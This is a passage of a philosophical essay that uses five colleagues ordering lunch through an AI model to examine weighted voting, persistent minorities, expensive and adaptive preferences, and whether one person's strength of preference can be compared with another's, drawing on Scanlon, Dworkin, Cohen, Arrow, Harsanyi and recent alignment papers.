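In practice, stakes and feelings are harder to separate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that many theories of justice make a person's interests depend heavily on what that person thinks important. If Thai cooking is central to Dev's life, his craving may be part of his interests. They think only a general theory of justice can settle such questions. That would be hard to build into software that orders lunch, but they offer their principle as a rough guide and don't insist on exact proportions. Supporters of weighted votes also disagree about the basis for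 the weights. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* defends a criterion based on personal autonomy and argues that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections.

### When the same people lose every day

Suppose that the five colleagues order together from Monday to Friday and that nobody's tastes change. Three ways of deciding give these totals for the week:

| | Ana, Ben and Caro, each | Dev and Eli, each | Group total |
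|---|---|---|---|
| Daily vote (five pizzas) | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Highest sum each day (five Thai) | 10 | 50 | 130 |
| Turns by group size (three pizzas, two Thai) | 19 | 20 | 97 |

Under a daily vote, Dev and Eli are what political theorists call a persistent minority, a group that always loses because the same people always vote together. Their chance of getting their way drops from 69% to zero, even though the voting rule hasn't changed. Su identifies two kinds of response. Pure proceduralists consider this unlucky but not unfair, because each ballot has the same weight and, to someone who knew nothing about the voters' tastes, each voter would be equally likely to cast the deciding one. Moderate proceduralists reply that everyone does know the voters' tastes, so asking the minority to accept another vote is like asking them to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin.

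The moderates seem right about the lunches. Even Christiano, who defends equal votes, holds that a persistent minority is incompatible with publicly treating people as equals, and that institutions should be arranged so that no minority loses every time. This matters even when the majority isn't hostile. Ana may sincerely believe that Dev will come to like pizza. Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* and argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality because it ignores the power people have simply by belonging to a large group.

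Under intensity weighting, Dev and Eli win every day, and Ana, Ben and Caro lose. Their loss is smaller because they quite like Thai food, but they have no more control over lunch than Dev and Eli had under the vote. With weights of 10, 10, 3, 3 and 3, Dev and Eli win whenever they agree, whatever the others do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that a voter's weight and power can differ in this way. For example, someone with one vote who faces three people with two votes each can never affect the result.

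Weighting does not always protect a minority, either. If Dev and Eli scored Thai at only 4, pizza would win the sum as well as the vote, and they would get nothing all week. Their complaint would be as reasonable as before, though neither of them would care especially strongly about any one lunch. They would lack a share of the decisions, and an assistant could give them one by remembering who lost yesterday and taking turns, without measuring anyone's feelings. This would give each of them 8 points and reduce the group's total from 75 to 73. On the original scores, taking turns also leaves the worst-off colleague with 19 points, more than any other division of the week would.

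A stakes view could support the same schedule if it treated the week as one decision and gave enough priority to the worst off. If it judged each lunch separately, it would have the same problem as the daily sum. Su prefers to require the majority to justify its choices in public, because Su thinks minorities should be free to speak, be taken seriously and influence how people vote. That might persuade Ana to try Thai on Thursdays. But if she listens, explains herself politely and votes for pizza again, Dev still has no lunch he likes.

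### Voting body, host or arbitrator

How much these arguments matter for an AI depends on what sort of decision-maker it resembles. *Five to Four* (2014), an article about voting on courts, gives three usual grounds for majority decision: efficiency, finding the objectively best answer, and respect for political equality. Lunch has no objectively best answer, but the other two grounds apply if the colleagues are a voting body and the assistant only counts their votes. In that case, it should not discount Ana's vote because she sounds relaxed. The group can still tell it to take turns, or to give way to anyone who cares a great deal, because a body of equals can choose a rule other than majority voting.

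A dinner host who notices that Mr Smith is exhausted might suggest staying in to talk, and it would be odd for the other guests to demand a vote. Giving weight to felt intensity is most natural in this setting because the stakes are low, the guests can expect the same kindness another time, and the host knows them well enough to tell tiredness from a bad mood. An assistant that has read six lines of chat lacks that knowledge. Like a good host, it could still ask whether anyone would mind Thai today or find a restaurant that serves both cuisines.

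An arbitrator decides between competing claims by a standard that both sides can recognise. Such a standard gives little weight to "I really want it" and a lot to "a launch review depends on it", so the role suits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view best. The agents that ranked changes in the release queue were arbitrating in this way. An arbitrator also has to give reasons, which partly answers Christiano's worry about weights that nobody can see. But an arbitrator who considers each case alone could rule against Dev and Eli every day for a year, with a good reason each time.

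It also matters whether people can leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that the option to leave can sometimes replace a say in decisions in large, anonymous groups, but that in small groups it works mainly by making people listen to each other. They suggest that easier divorce may have improved negotiations within marriages. Dev's freedom to buy his own lunch might likewise improve negotiations in the office, and buying lunch would be much easier for him than leaving his job over a computing budget.

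The default behaviour of a model with millions of users is a different case, because nobody could know or hear from all of them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat it as a collective decision. They argue that the preferences of everyone a system affects should ideally count, and that improvised ways of combining feedback may marginalise whole groups. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would also apply to the choice of who gives feedback. A healthy annotator who compares two answers about dialysis has almost no stake in which one the model learns to give, while the patients who will rely on that answer have a large stake but usually give no feedback.

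## Which strong preferences should get no extra weight?

Even if the lunch assistant knew exactly how strongly each colleague felt, on one scale, and nobody could exaggerate, many philosophers would object to simply adding up the scores, though for different reasons. Suppose a man wants to build a monument to his god more than he wants anything else, and he asks his neighbours to help. One neighbour might refuse because of the preference's content, since people don't owe each other monuments. Another might object to its origin, because a preacher frightened the man into wanting it. A third might say the man is responsible for his preference, since he joined the religion knowing the sacrifices involved.

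These objections require different information. To judge the content of the man's preference, the neighbours only need to know what he wants. To judge its origin, they need to know his history, and to judge his responsibility for it, they also need to know what else he could have chosen. The objections can also conflict. If the preacher left him no real choice, the origin of his preference is worse, but he is less responsible for it.

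### Monuments and meals

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher Scanlon (1975) describes a believer who would give up a decent diet to build a monument, so the monument matters more to him than eating well. Scanlon denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is therefore as strong as his claim to help with getting enough food would be, even if both kinds of help would burden other people equally. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, quotes the central idea that the strength of a stranger's claim "need not be proportional to the importance he attaches to it". Scanlon allows that the man's devotion may give him some claim, but a weaker one than hunger would.

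Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. His own standard, urgency, is objective. He considers two possible sources for such a standard. Some interests may simply be more important than others, or urgency may be a convention, the best standard that people with different preferences can all accept when they justify decisions to each other. Urgency is therefore narrower than weighting by stakes, which can count projects that nobody else sees the point of.

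One argument for an objective standard is that it protects other people. According to Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, Scanlon worried that subjective standards let people with expensive tastes, or people who attach enormous importance to minor concerns, make excessive demands on others.

Critics reply that the standard overrides people's own values. Suppose the neighbours can give the believer £10 worth of food or £8 worth of bricks. He would rather have the bricks, and they would rather spend £8. If they help only with urgent needs, he gets the food, which everyone involved likes less. They could avoid this by giving him cash, with the amount based on his need for food, and letting him spend it as he liked. Bruenig goes further, arguing that cash transfers are income people are owed, not aid, so what they buy is their own business. He adds that if building monuments is a bad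 use of money, a society should ban it for rich and poor alike.

This is a good argument against using urgency to control how people spend what is already theirs. It is less helpful when people are still deciding who gets what, and some things can't be exchanged for money. Suppose an assistant has one clinic appointment left, and both a patient with chest pain and a patient who desperately wants a medical certificate for a skydiving holiday ask for it. Most people would give it to the patient with chest pain without asking who wanted it more.

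It is harder to say why some strong preferences should get no extra weight. Scanlon described the reasons for using an objective standard as "inconclusive and possibly circular". The circularity is that we call an interest urgent because it supports a strong claim, then explain the strong claim by saying that the interest is urgent. According to Darwall, Scanlon later moved to contractualism, which holds that an interest matters because it gives people reasonable grounds to reject a principle. This explains what the idea of urgency is for, but people who disagree about monuments may also disagree about what is reasonable.

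### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gains far more utility from whatever other people give up than they lose. A rule that maximises total utility would therefore give it everything, even if nothing it wants is objectionable.

A less extreme case raises the same problem. Suppose the five colleagues share 100 hours of computing time, and each extra hour is worth less to a person than the one before. Let the utility of $x_i$ hours to person *i* be

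$$u_i = k_i\sqrt{x_i}$$

where $k_i$ is 10 for Dev and 1 for everyone else. Total utility is highest when nobody would gain more than anyone else from another hour, which happens when each person's hours are proportional to $k_i^2$. The table compares this with two other rules.

| Aim | Hours for Dev | Hours for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 96.2 | 1.0 |
| Highest total of the square roots of utility | 53.7 | 11.6 |
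| Equal utility for everyone | 0.2 | 24.9 |

The second rule gives priority to people who are badly off, as in the previous section. It nearly halves Dev's share but doesn't remove the problem. If $k$ were 1,000 for Dev, he would get 96 hours under this rule too. Only a safeguard that doesn't depend on utility, such as a guaranteed minimum for each person, would protect the others no matter how keen Dev was.

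Defenders of adding up utilities often reply that the utility monster is too strange to be a useful test. Derek Parfit argued that nobody can imagine what such a life would be like. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, replies to fantastic counterexamples in general that our intuitions developed in ordinary circumstances and may need correcting in very unusual ones. That is plausible for a creature with millions of times anyone else's capacity for happiness, but less convincing for a colleague who is ten times as keen as the others. Dev's colleagues object to giving him 96 hours because of how little they get, not because of the content or origin of his preference or his responsibility for it.

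### Expensive tastes

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. Dev gets about 15 minutes because he is so easily satisfied. If he were ten times harder to satisfy than the others, equal utility would require giving him 96 hours. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes a similar example from John Rawls, in which one person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Making them equally satisfied would require giving the second person a higher income. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin gave an example that is harder to accept, in which Louis has the same welfare as everyone else and then deliberately cultivates an expensive taste.

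Dworkin was arguing against equality of welfare. Maximising total utility wouldn't automatically mean paying for Louis's taste, since the money might do more good elsewhere. But acquired tastes can still change which option has the highest total. Suppose Dev and Eli scored Thai food at 4, too low for it to win, until a year of Thai cookery classes raised both scores to 10. Thai food would then win at every lunch, and Ana, Ben and Caro would lose out because Dev and Eli had taken the classes.

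Dworkin concluded that people should have equal resources and pay for their own tastes, except for cravings they wish they didn't have. Richard Arneson thought Dworkin gave up on welfare too quickly. He proposed equal opportunity for welfare, under which people have no claim to compensation for welfare shortfalls that result from their own choices. Cohen points out that these choices include sacrifices for an ideal that demands self-denial. Arneson's view is therefore harsher than Scanlon's on the believer, who may have no claim to compensation even for hunger if he chose to go hungry for the sake of his monument.

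Cohen agrees that the difference between choice and luck is what matters, but he thinks people can be unlucky in more than their welfare. He describes a man whose legs are paralysed and who can move his arms better than most people, but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen thinks egalitarians would give the man a wheelchair regardless of how happy he was, which is a problem for theories that consider only welfare. He thinks they would also pay for medicine to prevent the pain, even though the man's arms work well, which is a problem for theories that consider only resources.

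Cohen applies this to people who need more heating than others to be comfortable. Under Dworkin's theory, they get no help because this need counts as an expensive taste. On Cohen's view, a colleague like this would have a good claim to extra weight in a decision about the office thermostat, because she didn't choose to feel cold.

But responsibility is hard to judge. Cohen says it is often unclear whether grumpy people are to blame for being so hard to please. He also finds a tension in Rawls's view. Rawls rejects extra reward for effort because he thinks people are only partly responsible for how hard they work, yet he makes them bear the full cost of tastes they only partly control. Scanlon doubts that choice is the right test. He thinks other people needn't pay for expensive tastes because such tastes are peripheral or idiosyncratic, whether or not anyone chose them.

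The cookery classes support some of Scanlon's doubts. If responsibility alone decided the weight, Dev's score would count as 4 because he took a class, but as 10 if he had grown up eating Thai food, even though Ana would lose the same amount either way. Discounting acquired tastes would also penalise people for learning to enjoy things. The discount is more convincing when the choice was careless and easy to avoid, as with Cohen's shopper, who buys groceries at an expensive store because he can't be bothered to walk to a cheaper one. A researcher who ignored a deadline all month and now desperately needs the whole computing budget is in a similar position.

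### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

Deprivation can also make preferences too weak. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preference formation" for cases where people unintentionally stop wanting what they can't have. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

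Amartya Sen argued that desire and happiness are both poor measures of how people are doing, because someone who has been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert region of India who had no reliable clean water but didn't seem angry about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. An assistant that weighted preferences by intensity would have given their need for water less weight before the programme than after it, although they needed it just as much before.

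The same thing could happen at the office. Suppose the colleagues vote every day, and after months of pizza Dev and Eli stop looking forward to Thai food. If their scores for Thai food fall from 10 to 4, pizza has the higher total score as well as the most votes. The voting rule would have produced the scores that now seem to justify it. GroupTravelBench, the travel-planning benchmark described earlier, has a related flaw because it counts travellers who give up a flight as completely satisfied with the train.

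One possible response is to use informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they understood the alternatives. That may help the women in Nussbaum's example, who could learn what clean water would do for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers this a partial solution, because when people's values really have changed under pressure, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. An AI that tries to satisfy people's current preferences also risks changing them. If Dev accepts pizza without complaint and the assistant takes that as evidence that he likes it, it will keep ordering pizza, and he may grow used to it.

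But contentment isn't always a sign of damage. A person who becomes disabled may find a new way of life that they wouldn't exchange for the old one, and it would be insulting to tell them that their happiness doesn't count. Cohen's wheelchair example suggests how to avoid that insult. Egalitarians can offer Tiny Tim a wheelchair without deciding whether his cheerfulness is authentic, and he can turn it down. This works better for basic needs such as water and mobility than for lunch, where nobody can say how much Dev ought to want Thai food.

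### Preferences about other people

Dworkin also distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or do, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people too much influence. Suppose Ben and Caro each add 6 points to pizza because they know how much Ana loves it. Pizza now wins 27 to 26, though nobody will enjoy it more than before. Ana's taste has counted three times, and Dev loses because fewer friends added points on his behalf.

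Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, ignoring antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards a malicious person doesn't require helping them hurt someone. Rawls had similarly objected to giving any weight to the pleasure people take in discriminating against others. Cohen thinks this objection defeats any view that counts all welfare, but that supporters of such a view can switch to counting only inoffensive welfare.

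Dworkin's broader exclusion would remove much that seems worth counting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that concern for others may be part of a preference rather than an outside influence on it, as when a parent cares about a child's well-being. Whether counting such a preference gives the child too much weight depends on whether the child is also represented. If a parent and child both use a family's holiday assistant, adding the parent's wish for the child to have fun may count the child twice, but if only the parent uses it, that wish may be the only way the child influences the plan.

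Goodin uses "laundering" to mean removing objectionable preferences before making a decision. Rights do something similar afterwards by blocking harmful results. Goodin thinks rights aren't enough, because an official body damages people's dignity when it treats others' contempt for them as a legitimate reason. He points out that legislatures already forbid members to insult each other and suggests extending the same courtesy to citizens. He answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that ignoring a demand is milder than forcing someone to act against their will, and that the person's other preferences often justify ignoring it.

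Goodin also argues that people launder their own preferences when they make collective decisions. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters give up little by voting on principle. He cites research finding that voters who re-elected governments in prosperous times were responding to the national economy, not to their own finances. If he is right, an assistant could encourage the same habit by asking what lunch would be fair to the group, but the answers would not measure how much each person wanted each meal.

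Laundering has limits. Goodin concedes that banning racist talk in a legislature wouldn't stop members from passing racist laws for other stated reasons. Likewise, an assistant could give no weight to "pizza, because Dev hates it", but if a colleague learned to leave out the reason, the preference would get full weight. Dev might then still get pizza, though without the insult.

### Preferences as a target for AI

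Each of these exclusions requires a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the strength of the preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue on similar grounds that preferences are the wrong target for AI. They think people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are only evidence of what matters. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, covers how to pursue a set of preferences consistently, but not whether those preferences are acceptable.

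They illustrate the problem with a survey that asks whether people would personally enjoy an AI that generates copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, adding up the answers may show what would give users the most enjoyment, but not what would be right once we consider the law and the people whose work the AI copies. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also worry that if most annotators don't notice that an image is demeaning, a model trained on their answers will probably cause harm. A developer could instead choose annotators from the groups most affected or, in cases of serious disagreement, give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

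That last suggestion is an extreme form of intensity weighting, so it would need some of the safeguards discussed above. Without them, an annotator who couldn't bear any favourable mention of a rival religion might decide what everyone else could read.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single preference score can work in narrow settings where people are happy to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Choosing an ordinary office lunch seems similar. For broader uses, they want AI systems to follow role-specific standards negotiated by the people affected. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should promote its user's interests and values without harming others.

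A supporter of preferences can answer part of this well by pointing out that people have preferences about rules as well as outcomes. They may prefer a rule that protects writers even if they would enjoy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that everyone might support the copyright veto on reflection, so the supporter could accept it on that basis and still let preferences decide everything else. This answer is weaker when people would still disagree after careful thought. A committed racist might go on preferring racist rules, and anyone who excludes that preference is relying on a value that doesn't come from adding up preferences.

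People may not agree on negotiated standards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and expect agreement on principles to be easier than agreement on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. But predicting what people would agree to requires judging how serious their objections are, which may bring back questions about intensity. Real negotiations also depend on who can take part. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities if some communities lack the institutions needed to support these methods.

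The five colleagues could probably agree to put allergies first and ignore spite. Ana could accept both rules and still want a vote on whatever was left, while Dev wanted to add up the scores.

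## Can one person's strength of preference be compared with another's?

Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point on Dev's scale means the same as a point on Ana's. Suppose someone divides all of Dev's and Eli's scores by ten:

| | Pizza | Thai | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Caro, each | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev and Eli, each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Pizza now wins by 15 to 8. But changing the unit doesn't affect any choice Dev or Eli would make, even among gambles, so their choices can't show whether 10 or 1 is the right number.

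List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. Jevons added that nobody could ever discover the difference if it applied to all feelings equally.

Comparisons between people can concern levels or units. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2017) gives an example of each. Comparing levels, Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. Comparing units, the gap between them was larger than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child. Adding up the lunch scores requires only comparable units. The assistant has to compare Dev's gain with Ana's loss, but it doesn't need to know which of them is happier overall.

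### What Robbins denied

The best-known argument that no evidence can settle the unit for comparing people's preferences comes from the economist Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins was attacking a popular argument for redistributing income, which held that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should increase total satisfaction. He accepted that one person values each extra pound less than the last, but denied that we can infer from this whether a rich person's last pound brings less satisfaction than a poor person's.

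If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Testing their blood wouldn't settle it either, since, as Robbins put it, "that would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". He imagined someone who insisted that members of his own caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call this view hateful but couldn't prove it wrong.

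Robbins objected to calling it science to assume that everyone is equally capable of satisfaction. He did not deny that people compare one another's satisfaction all the time, or that a society can have good reasons for making this assumption. He accepted it as convenient and firmly believed that modern societies built on any other were unstable. He also thought economists should reflect on ethics, just as botanists may have views about the layout of gardens. Robbins's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a short comment from 1938, describes the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". Mises Wire, a site that favours the Austrian school of economics, points out that the comment does not dismiss comparisons as meaningless.

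Many economists of the time thought Robbins had set the standard too high. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* describes several of their replies. Lindley Fraser argued that all social relations involve this kind of uncertainty, so a social science has to accept it. Terence Hutchison thought economists could define comparisons by people's observable reactions to stimuli. Robbins could give Hutchison the same answer he gave to the blood test, that this measures reactions. Fraser's reply is harder to dismiss. The family with one can of soup couldn't prove that Adam's disgust was stronger than Eve's mild liking, but it would have been strange for them to decide by tossing a coin.

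Other economists tried to give advice without comparing people. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, add that the test still compares people implicitly, because it in effect values an extra dollar equally for everyone, rich or poor.

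### What groups can decide without comparisons

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a group can do very little with ordinal information alone. Suppose a rule turns the five colleagues' scores into a group ranking of at least three options. Arrow's theorem concerns four conditions:

- The rule works whatever scores people have.
- If everyone likes one option better than another, the group ranks it higher.
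- The group's ranking of two options depends only on people's scores for those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

If the scores show only the order of each person's preferences and can't be compared across people, no rule that always produces a consistent ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Awarding points for each place in people's rankings avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose the assistant gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and splits the points for ties. Pizza and Thai food then get 7 points each. If Dev and Eli come to like salad better than pizza, Thai wins by 7 to 6. If they come to like it less than pizza, pizza wins by 8 to 7. The choice between pizza and Thai therefore depends on how Dev and Eli rank salad, which wins in neither case.

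Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how the theorem depends on the information that a rule can use. He asked which changes to the scores leave the available information the same, and required a rule to give the same answer before and after any such change. These are four of the cases:

| Information | Changes that make no difference | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Each person's scores can stretch in any way that keeps their order | None |
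| Cardinal, no comparison | Each person's zero and unit can change separately | None |
| Cardinal, comparable units | Each person's zero can change separately, but everyone's unit changes together | Choose the highest total |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Everyone's scores can stretch together in any way that keeps their order | Choose whatever is best for the worst-off person |

The last two rules need different information. If Dev and Eli each add 10 to all their scores, Thai still beats pizza by 11 points in total. But the best choice for the worst-off person changes from Thai to pizza, because Ana, Ben and Caro are now the worst off under either meal. List shows that a shared zero, such as a common dividing line between pleasure and pain, would also avoid the theorem's conclusion.

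Cardinal information alone doesn't help. For one person, it consists of ratios between gaps, and comparing two gaps takes at least three options, but Arrow's third condition lets the group look at only two at a time. With two options and a free choice of zero and unit, Ana's scores of 5 and 2 can become 1 and 0 if we subtract 2 and divide by 3. Dev's scores of 10 and 0 can also become 1 and 0 if we divide by 10. The scores then show only which meal each person prefers, so the theorem applies as before. Gambles can reveal everything about each person's gaps without giving the group a way to add Ana's to Dev's.

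### Harsanyi's two arguments

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems more promising, because it arrives at a sum from premises that don't mention comparisons. It assumes that each person's choices among gambles meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and that the group's choices meet them too. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. The group must then rank options as if by the score

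$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

where $u_i$ is person *i*'s utility and $w_i$ is a fixed weight. If the group also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody objects, all the weights are positive.

The assumption about indifference means that the group's score for a gamble can depend only on each person's expected utility. If the group tosses a coin to choose between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and the group's score must also be halfway between its scores for them. Only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities always behaves like this, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

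But the theorem doesn't provide the weights. If everyone's weight is 1, the colleagues order Thai food. If Dev and Eli each have a weight of 0.1, the group orders pizza. Both choices satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Since only the product of weight and utility affects the choice, a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the unit of each person's utility. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise about the group's choices. If the group considers pizza and Thai equally good, then under this premise it can't consider a coin toss between them better, even though the toss would give each side a chance.

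Harsanyi's other argument does provide weights. It uses a hypothetical observer who has an equal chance of becoming any of the five colleagues, with that person's tastes, so each colleague has a weight of one-fifth. On the original scores, Thai food has an expected utility of 5.2 and pizza has 3, so the observer chooses Thai. But to calculate these figures, the observer must already know how becoming Dev with a Thai meal compares with becoming Ana with a pizza.

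Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies to both arguments. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles, and the differences between them may not match differences in well-being. Suppose Dev and Eli had scored Thai at 4, so that pizza won the sum by 15 to 14. If each person's well-being is really the square root of their score, Thai wins instead, by 8.2 to 6.7. Everyone would make the same choices among gambles whether well-being equals the score or its square root. If it is the square root, those choices imply that the colleagues like taking risks with their own well-being.

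Greaves and Lederman note that philosophers still disagree about this, and that John Broome is among those who defend treating the gaps as equivalent. The objection matters less to someone who wants to count strength of preference for its own sake, but they would still face the earlier problem of separating feelings about risk from feelings about food.

### Imagining being someone else

People usually compare feelings by imagining themselves in each other's place. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1995 that this amounts to simulation. To judge how much Dev minds eating pizza, Ana imagines having his tastes and uses her own mind to work out the reaction. Her judgement can be reliable if their minds work in similar ways, and whether they do is partly a question for psychology. Goldman's argument gives less support to comparisons by software, which has no experience of hunger to draw on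 and would have to learn from comparisons that people had made.

Harsanyi also relied on similarity. He thought that when two people behave and react alike in every observable way, it is unwarranted to suppose that one of them secretly feels more. On this view, anyone who divides Dev's scores by ten needs a reason. List contrasts this with a sceptical reply Donald Davidson described, that we have no scientific reason to suppose anything about the comparison, even that the two feel the same. Harsanyi's rule seems more sensible for daily life, but it only provides a starting assumption, and Dev and Ana do not react alike.

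Another approach uses what philosophers call extended preferences, which are preferences about being one person in one situation rather than another person in another. Suppose Ben must choose lunch without knowing whether he will spend the day as Ana or as Dev, with that person's tastes. Let *p* be his chance of being Ana. If he thinks the original scores are right, he will be indifferent between the meals when

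$$3p = 10(1-p)$$

so *p* is 10/13, or about 77%. Conversely, if Ben changes his mind at 77%, his choices imply that Dev's gap is more than three times Ana's. The gamble method can therefore fix a unit across people, at least according to Ben.

Ben's answer would be enough if everyone's extended preferences were the same, as Harsanyi and Arrow believed. Harsanyi argued that tastes differ only because people have different genes and histories. He thought that if the description of each life included those causes, everyone would rank the lives the same way. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values a high salary. Olga may know exactly what made Neil a happy banker and still prefer to be a happy academic, because her history made her care about different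 things.

If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, which brings back the problem the method was supposed to solve. Greaves and Lederman found that combining extended preferences runs into a difficulty related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend rules that give up the third condition, so that options outside a pair can affect how the pair ranks.

Greaves and Lederman also argue that extended preferences can't rescue the theory that a person's well-being consists in satisfying their own preferences. Olga might think so little of bankers' values that, if she had to be Neil, she would rather work in a university than a bank, regardless of what Neil wanted. If preferences like hers count, the theory may imply that Neil is better off with a life he dislikes, which contradicts its starting point.

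The theory could instead require rational people's preferences to match any facts about who is better off. But whenever rational people disagreed about which of two lives was better, there could be no such fact. A single rational eccentric who thought education was harmful could make it untrue that an educated person was better off than an otherwise similar person without an education. The theory could avoid this by requiring rational people to agree about everything. Greaves and Lederman think it would then be circular, because it would explain well-being in terms of what rational people prefer, and rationality partly in terms of preferring what makes people better off.

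They don't reject the idea of extended preferences. People can prefer to be someone else, just as a sick person can prefer to be healthy while knowing that recovery is impossible. A lunch assistant needs much less than a complete theory of well-being. If all five colleagues would choose Thai food given an equal chance of being Ana or Dev, they agree that Dev's gap is larger than Ana's, even if they disagree on the ratio.

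Davidson, a philosopher of language and mind, thought that comparison begins even earlier. To understand Dev at all, Ana has to assume that most of his beliefs are sensible and that he mostly wants things she can see some point in wanting. She uses her own beliefs and desires as a standard when she attributes any desire to him, so on Davidson's view she is already comparing the two of them. This helps explain why such comparisons come naturally. But Ana can understand what Dev wants and why without knowing whether his score should be 10 or 1.

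### Is there a fact to discover?

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), Daniel Hausman argues that the search for a way to compare people's preferences goes wrong if well-being means satisfied preferences. On that view, he says, a utility only shows where an option stands in someone's ranking. Two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied, and two people at the top are equally well off. Ordinal information gives no way to compare people in between. Counting the options above and below a person's position doesn't help, since there is no natural way to count options, and including gambles makes their number infinite.

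Hausman thinks that if people's preferences are cardinal and have a top and a bottom, the correct way to compare them is to assign 1 to the best thing each person can conceive of and 0 to the worst. The scale therefore covers far more than the options on a lunch menu. He thinks this normalisation follows from taking the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being literally, and he doesn't defend it as fair. In his view, anyone who says that Dev's worst is worse than Ana's must be thinking of something other than satisfied preferences.

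The method oddly counts someone who is good at imagining bliss as worse off than someone in the same circumstances who can't imagine much better. Hausman blames the theory of well-being for this and doesn't conclude that we should stop comparing people. In her 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the method fails. She adds that if a theory must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, as he requires, other plausible theories of the good may fail too.

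List is more optimistic. He compares the problem to translation, using an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A stranger says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", and no observation of the stranger's speech will rule that out if we adjust the rest of the translation to fit. Translators still choose "rabbit", for good reasons such as simplicity and convention.

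List then supposes that we had far better evidence about utility, including people's facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity. Even this would not settle the comparison unless we assumed that everyone shows their feelings in the same way. Dev's real scores could be a tenth of those in the original table, and every observation would still fit if he were ten times as expressive as we thought. List distinguishes the claim that evidence alone cannot settle the comparison from the stronger claim that there is no fact about who feels more. He thinks comparison is possible in either case.

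He suggests two ways to choose a scale. One is to assume that the same signs mean the same strength of feeling in everyone, unless we have a reason to think otherwise. The other is to stipulate that moving between two situations of special moral importance, such as from severe deprivation to plenty, is an equal gain for everybody. With cardinal information about each person, that is enough to fix the units. Neither choice is purely empirical, which is close to what Robbins said. But people can defend both with reasons, so an assistant's designers don't have to pick a unit at random.

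### Deciding with a rough unit

Sen pointed out that comparing welfare across a group doesn't always require an exact unit. He asked whether total welfare fell when Nero burned Rome. Someone who rejects all comparisons between people can't say that it did, because Nero's pleasure might have outweighed everyone else's suffering. But anyone who thinks there is some limit to how much more Nero could feel than an ordinary Roman can answer the question without knowing where that limit is. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) develops a mathematical model of approximate comparisons, using an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

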